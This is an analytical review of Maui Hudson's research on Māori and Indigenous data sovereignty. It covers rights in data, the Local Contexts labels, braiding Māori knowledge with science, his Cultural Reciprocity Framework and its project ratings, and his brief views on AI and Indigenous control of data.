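One difficulty with principles is that nobody can enforce them in court. Hudson, Carroll and colleagues (2023) accept this in *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data* and set out twelve rights instead. They hope that Indigenous peoples will write these rights into their own codes and that states will put them into law. They drew the rights from a review of the data sovereignty literature and existing practice, which they circulated through GIDA's networks for comment. They base the rights' authority on Indigenous peoples' inherent right to govern themselves and on the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not itself a binding treaty.

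Six of the rights concern a community's ability to get data and use it to govern itself. They are the rights to self-determination, to reclaim, to possess, to use, to consent and to refuse. The right to use includes practical matters such as log-in details, readable formats and training. A community may also use its data commercially. The right to possess means bringing data under the community's legal control, which it can do by agreement even when the servers are elsewhere.

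The other six are the rights to govern, to define, to privacy, to know, to association and to benefit. They concern decisions about data, whoever holds it. Under the right to know, a community could find out where its data is, how people have used it and who has had access to it. The right to association means that information about origins stays with the data and that users give credit.

Those two would mainly require institutions to keep some records, but others would demand much more of them. The right to privacy belongs to the group as well as its members and can extend to erasing data, and the right to refuse lets a community withdraw permission already given. If a community used either of these rights after a study was published, other scientists might be unable to check the result. Hudson acknowledges that the rights may need balancing against one another and that some will take precedence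 in a given case. He would decide by talking to the community concerned, which is sensible for a single project but harder for a repository holding data from hundreds of communities.

The list makes the general claim easier to argue about. For example, a museum director who doesn't know what "data sovereignty" would involve can still say whether the museum could tell an iwi who had downloaded its records.

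### Local Contexts and the Whakatōhea labels

Jane Anderson, an anthropologist at New York University, co-founded Local Contexts and helped write both the CARE Principles and the paper on rights. The organisation's Traditional Knowledge Labels are for cultural material such as songs, stories and recordings. Its Biocultural Labels, which Hudson helped develop, are for biological specimens and data from them. Each label is a short notice attached to a digital record or physical item, and can cover origins, protocols and permitted uses.

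Whakatōhea, Hudson's iwi, tried them in a pilot project with two other iwi, Te Roroa and Ngāti Maru ki Taranaki. Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development, funded the project and Te Kotahi Research Institute managed it. Whakatōhea was already contributing Māori knowledge to research on aquaculture and the ocean, and wanted to keep doing so without losing control of what it shared.

Whakatōhea wrote the text for its labels, using label types supplied by Local Contexts. Staff first talked to the iwi's council of elders, then held a workshop where community members learned about intellectual property and drafted each label together. The iwi's digital team then applied the labels to an app for waiata (songs), the iwi's digital archive, its plan for managing the sea and coast, and old recordings from Ngā Taonga Sound and Vision, the national audiovisual archive. The labels also exist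 in Māori and in sign language.

The hardest case was a database belonging to Manaaki Whenua, a government-owned research institute whose collections include specimens from Whakatōhea territory. The iwi put Biocultural Labels on the records. It controls its Local Contexts account and decides where its labels go, but the database is open, so anyone can copy a record and ignore the label. Hudson concedes this "isn't direct governance" and says the labels express how the iwi would like people to use the data.

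A label can still show researchers whom to ask, and it makes it difficult for them to claim later that they didn't know the origin. But its effect depends on readers choosing to respect it, or on a journal or museum requiring them to. Labels are therefore a poor substitute for controlled access when a community wants to prevent a use altogether.

Hudson also reports, correctly, that Whakatōhea had its labels included in its Treaty settlement legislation. Section 7 of New Zealand's *Whakatōhea Claims Settlement Act 2024* refers to them briefly, recording that "Whakatōhea have applied traditional knowledge labels to the historical account" in the deed of settlement. That account covers the Crown's invasion of 1865 and the confiscations that followed. The reference by itself places no duty on anyone who copies or quotes the account.

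## Views on combining Māori knowledge with science, and on AI

Hudson argues that people can use Māori knowledge and science together in ways that benefit Māori, provided Māori communities have enough control to choose how. This is the third of his main positions and the subject of his thesis. He calls this braiding, a term he takes from the Center for Braiding Indigenous Knowledge and Science, an American research centre he works with. The centre adapted the term from an Anishinaabe idea. Like the strands of a braid, the two kinds of knowledge should hold together without merging, and each should keep its integrity.

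The practical argument for braiding is that the two kinds of knowledge provide different information. Hudson cites work by Moller and colleagues on customary harvesting. Scientists tend to collect data over large areas for short periods and look at averages, while people who harvest a species have often watched it for much longer and notice the extremes. Both kinds of observation would help someone work out whether a bird population is shrinking.

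Māori may still get nothing back when others use their knowledge. Hudson gives the example of the French sociologist Marcel Mauss, whose 1925 essay on gifts drew on the Māori concept of hau, or essence. Mauss took the concept from letters that Tamati Ranapiri had written to an anthropologist. According to the Māori scholar Georgina Stewart, Mauss read more into the letters than they warranted. The essay became one of the most discussed works in anthropology. Hudson considers it an early case of braiding, but with "no real value to the Māori community".

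### Two projects on water

Hudson's own projects have had mixed results. One, Ngā Tohu o te Taiao, looked for ways to measure the state of traditional foods, for use in a new freshwater policy. It began at a workshop where Māori researchers and freshwater scientists formed groups and pitched ideas to a panel. No iwi took part, so the iwi partners the team later approached could only join a project whose objectives the researchers had already set.

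The team worked out which kinds of Māori knowledge suit which parts of freshwater management. Knowledge of why a river matters is relevant to the goals, for example, while knowledge of where eels used to be plentiful is more useful for monitoring. But Hudson says nobody coordinated the effort to get the results to policymakers. He also concludes that having Māori researchers on a team doesn't give an iwi authority over the project.

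The Moana Project went better, partly because Whakatōhea was involved from the start. Kimberley Maxwell, a recent PhD graduate from the iwi, knew the principal investigator, Moninya Roughan. Roughan's team planned to model currents and marine heatwaves for the seafood industry, and Whakatōhea had an interest in this because it farms mussels offshore. Hudson led the strand on Māori knowledge, which included research with navigators who sail without instruments. It also produced a marine plan for Whakatōhea, which he describes as the first by any iwi.

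Funding for that strand went directly to the Māori researchers and the iwi. Māori ideas had much less influence on the rest of the project, and Hudson admits that they didn't often appear in the scientific outputs.

### The Cultural Reciprocity Framework

Hudson used these experiences and other people's research to draw up the Cultural Reciprocity Framework, a checklist for judging how well a project braids the two kinds of knowledge. He calls it his primary new output in the thesis abstract. The framework has four dimensions, each with four attributes, and he links the dimensions to the four questions in *Te Ara Tika*.

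| Dimension | What it covers | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural authority | Respect for Indigenous leadership | Governance of the project, of resources and of data; power to set rules and processes |
| Cultural alignment | Respect for Indigenous aspirations | Project purpose; Indigenous roles; Indigenous development; capacity building |
| Cultural integrity | Respect for Indigenous values | Community engagement; Indigenous ethics; data access and use; recognition |
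| Cultural veracity | Respect for Indigenous knowledge | Provenance; context; Indigenous logics and language; Indigenous review |

The assessor rates each attribute yes, no, M or not applicable. Hudson does not define M, but he uses it for partial cases. For instance, the purpose of the Moana Project gets an M because scientists chose the main topic, but the topic also suited Māori interests. The assessor then rates the project's impact as negligible, limited, moderate, significant or major.

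Before using the checklist, Hudson discussed it with Māori and Indigenous colleagues, some of whom questioned words such as "respect" and "veracity". He also showed it to leaders of the Whakatōhea trust board, who had found it hard to keep their partnerships with scientific institutions fair. The chief executive wanted to use it in governing the iwi as well as in research.

### Ratings for twelve projects

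Hudson then rated twelve of his own projects. Two were case studies of Whakatōhea. One, led by a science institute, examined how the trust board's values affected its investments, and produced a tool for measuring each value. The tool measures leadership, for example, by the number of seats the iwi holds on a company's board. The other, led by Linda Tuhiwai Smith, produced the Whakatōhea Transformation Framework, a set of steps for recovering from the confiscation of the iwi's land. The table shows how many yeses each project received.

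| Project | Authority | Alignment | Integrity | Veracity | Total | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Contexts labels pilot | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 | Major |
| *Te Ara Tika* | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 13 | Major |
| CARE Principles | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | Major |
| Whakatōhea Transformation Framework | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 13 | Significant |
| *Te Mata Ira* | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 | Significant |
| Te Mana o te Raraunga model | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | Significant |
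| Moana Project | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Moderate |
| Freshwater project | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | Moderate |
| Paper on rights in data | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Moderate |
| Paper on open genomic data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | Moderate |
| Gene-editing project | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Moderate |
| Whakatōhea investment tool | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Moderate |

The total is somewhat related to impact, since no project with fewer than 12 yeses had more than moderate impact. But the four projects that scored exactly 12 ranged from moderate to major impact.

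The clearest comparison is between the CARE Principles and the Moana Project. CARE gets only one yes for authority, because GIDA looks after the principles but controls no money or datasets. The Moana Project gets three, because Māori sat on its governing bodies, held their own contracts and helped decide how to share data. Hudson still rates CARE as major and the Moana Project as moderate. He says this is partly because the Moana Project only recently finished, so its rating may rise.

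Hudson thinks cultural authority, either during a project or afterwards, had the greatest effect on impact. His ratings don't support the part about authority during a project, because the Moana Project scored highest on it. Alignment fits better, since all three major projects have full marks for it, as do two of the three significant ones but only one of the six moderate ones. With twelve projects, this could easily be chance.

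His case therefore rests on what happened afterwards. He says that an Indigenous body endorsed each of the three major projects and that official bodies then adopted the results, which he calls "dual authorisation". For example, GIDA endorsed CARE, and UNESCO and others then included it in their policies. He says the projects he ranks as significant had only one of the two. That is true of *Te Mata Ira* and the Te Mana o te Raraunga model, which entered official policy without a formal Māori endorsement. But the Whakatōhea Transformation Framework seems to have had both, since the iwi's trust board used it and it is now part of the iwi's agreements with Crown agencies. It may rank lower only because it applies to one iwi.

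A bigger problem is that Hudson judges impact largely by official adoption, so the two are bound to go together. He gives CARE his top rating mainly because so many policy documents refer to it, but by his own remark about "virtue signalling", such references aren't enough.

Hudson acknowledges several other limits. He was a principal investigator or key researcher on all twelve projects, and he accepts that an assessor who knows a project well may be biased. The attributes are proxies for personal qualities that are hard to measure, such as a researcher's motives. The checklist covers what a team should do but not how to do it. He says the most impactful outcomes came from work he and others did after the research, most of it unfunded, so a high rating may reflect his persistence as much as the project's design.

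He doesn't list two further weaknesses. He used the same twelve projects to develop the framework and to test it, so it was always likely to suit them. He also rates similar cases inconsistently. Where a project produced no data, he sometimes marks data access as "no" and sometimes as "not applicable", so a "no" doesn't always mean that a project fell short. A better test would be for an iwi and its scientific partners to rate the same project separately and then compare their ratings.

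### The institute's 2026 framework

Te Kotahi Research Institute has since built the checklist into its research policy. *He Rangahau Tauutuutu Research Reciprocity Framework* (Manukau, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it as a planning template, without the impact scale. Researchers can use the template to design a project, which is probably a better use than scoring one afterwards.

The new framework, published in February 2026, goes beyond the checklist by describing what should happen after a project ends. Under the framework, a research project should contribute to a wider cause, and a Māori organisation should eventually take over the work. Manukau and colleagues give examples of this. An independent Māori trust now runs SING Aotearoa, the genomics training programme. Te Mana Raraunga has taken over Indigidata Aotearoa, a similar programme for data skills that began at the institute.

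The framework also encourages outside partners to put part of a project's funding towards training and Indigenous priorities, such as returning land, though it doesn't specify how much. It recommends that researchers budget at the start for sharing their results, and includes a price list. A one-page visual summary costs $3,000 to $5,000, and a two-day summit for 200 people costs $150,000. This partly addresses the problem of unfunded follow-up work that Hudson describes in his thesis.

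Each part of the framework includes a question for researchers, such as whom they are engaging with or how they will share benefits. The questionnaire at the back omits the question about Indigenous data sovereignty, presumably by oversight.

### The case against braiding

Some Indigenous critics reject braiding Indigenous knowledge with science altogether. Hudson reports that they argue Indigenous communities already have the answers to their own problems and don't need other people's sciences to save them. Others think braiding dilutes Indigenous knowledge and threatens its authenticity.

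A good deal of evidence supports the critics, and much of it appears in Hudson's literature review. Earlier attempts to integrate Indigenous knowledge into science often erased it or repeated colonial habits of extraction. Muhl and colleagues found that science and its tools, such as modelling, still dominate most joint projects. A scientist building a model can use a date or a fish count, but not the obligations that come with it or the rules about who may know it. If funders keep rewarding the parts that scientists can use, people may gradually neglect the rest. On this view, a community may protect its knowledge better by keeping it to itself than by negotiating good terms for sharing it.

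The critics could also cite Hudson's own ratings. He gives the gene-editing project no yeses for authority. He gives only six of the twelve projects a yes for project governance, and one of those is the Moana Project, which he describes as "researcher governed" with Māori participation.

Hudson replies that research ranges from work Indigenous people do for themselves to Indigenous communities' use of Western science. He thinks communities should have enough control to choose where in that range they work, and they may choose not to braid the knowledge systems at all. He also argues that knowledge systems stay alive by taking in new ideas, and that communities have to respond to change anyway. Whakatōhea, for example, must consider the warming sea when deciding how to invest in mussels. He accepts that some people will see the results as progress and others as dilution.

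This is a good answer to objections to outsiders imposing braiding. It is weaker against the claim that mixing harms the knowledge itself, because a community could choose freely and still lose something. One iwi's choice can also affect others that share the same knowledge. The control Hudson treats as a condition is often missing, even in projects he helped to run.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine set up a committee to study how scientists and Indigenous communities produce knowledge together. Its Indigenous members wanted a process with more Indigenous input. The committee couldn't agree on an approach, and the academies suspended the study.

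### Artificial intelligence

Hudson's main statement on AI is a single paragraph near the end of the thesis. He expects Indigenous people to keep criticising the technology for its effects on their practices and values, which he describes as mostly negative, and for unequal access to its benefits. He also expects some of them to collaborate with the companies that make it. He predicts that communities will then argue over whether the resulting mixtures of knowledge are authentic, as they have with earlier technologies.

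He believes communities already have the ethical principles to handle this, if they keep the authority to make their own decisions. He worries that communities may not be able to train enough people who understand both Indigenous knowledge and the science in time to influence the decisions.

The condition about authority is harder to meet with AI than with most of the science Hudson has worked on. A plant-breeding institute that wants Māori views has to ask for them, and can give Māori researchers their own budget, but a company can train a model on text from the public web without approaching an iwi. Hudson doesn't discuss this difference, although he concedes a similar problem, that anyone can ignore the labels on open databases.

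When Hudson writes about control, he means Indigenous communities' control over their knowledge and decisions. The thesis doesn't discuss catastrophic risk from AI or whether people could lose control of advanced systems.

His other work on AI is mostly indirect. He says the Te Mana o te Raraunga model provided a framework for research on Māori views of AI in health, but doesn't report what that research found. In his paragraph on AI he cites a 2022 paper by Shedlock and Hudson, but this appears to be a different Hudson, since the reference list gives the initial P. Before he became a full professor, he appeared with Karaitiana Taiuru and Megan Tapsell on *Maori Data Sovereignty*, an episode of the AI Australia podcast. According to the episode description, the guests called on corporations to involve Indigenous people and pay them fairly.

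Manukau and colleagues credit Tikanga in Technology, a project of the institute Hudson directs, with a framework for Māori control of algorithms, AI tools for recognising where material comes from, and a prototype that reads Māori text aloud. In 2022 the project co-hosted a two-day meeting on Māori AI. The University of Waikato's *Wānanga works to carve a pathway for Māori Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that Te Taka Keegan, a Waikato academic, told the meeting that Māori needed to own existing data about themselves and collect their own from a Māori perspective. The article doesn't quote Hudson.

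The Māori technologist Amber Craig is more wary of technology companies than Hudson is. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports Craig's warning that companies will take Māori data offshore and sell the knowledge back to Māori, and her hope of hosting data on Māori land. Hudson also wants Māori control, but he expects some communities to collaborate with technology companies. His main condition is that those communities keep the authority to make their own decisions.
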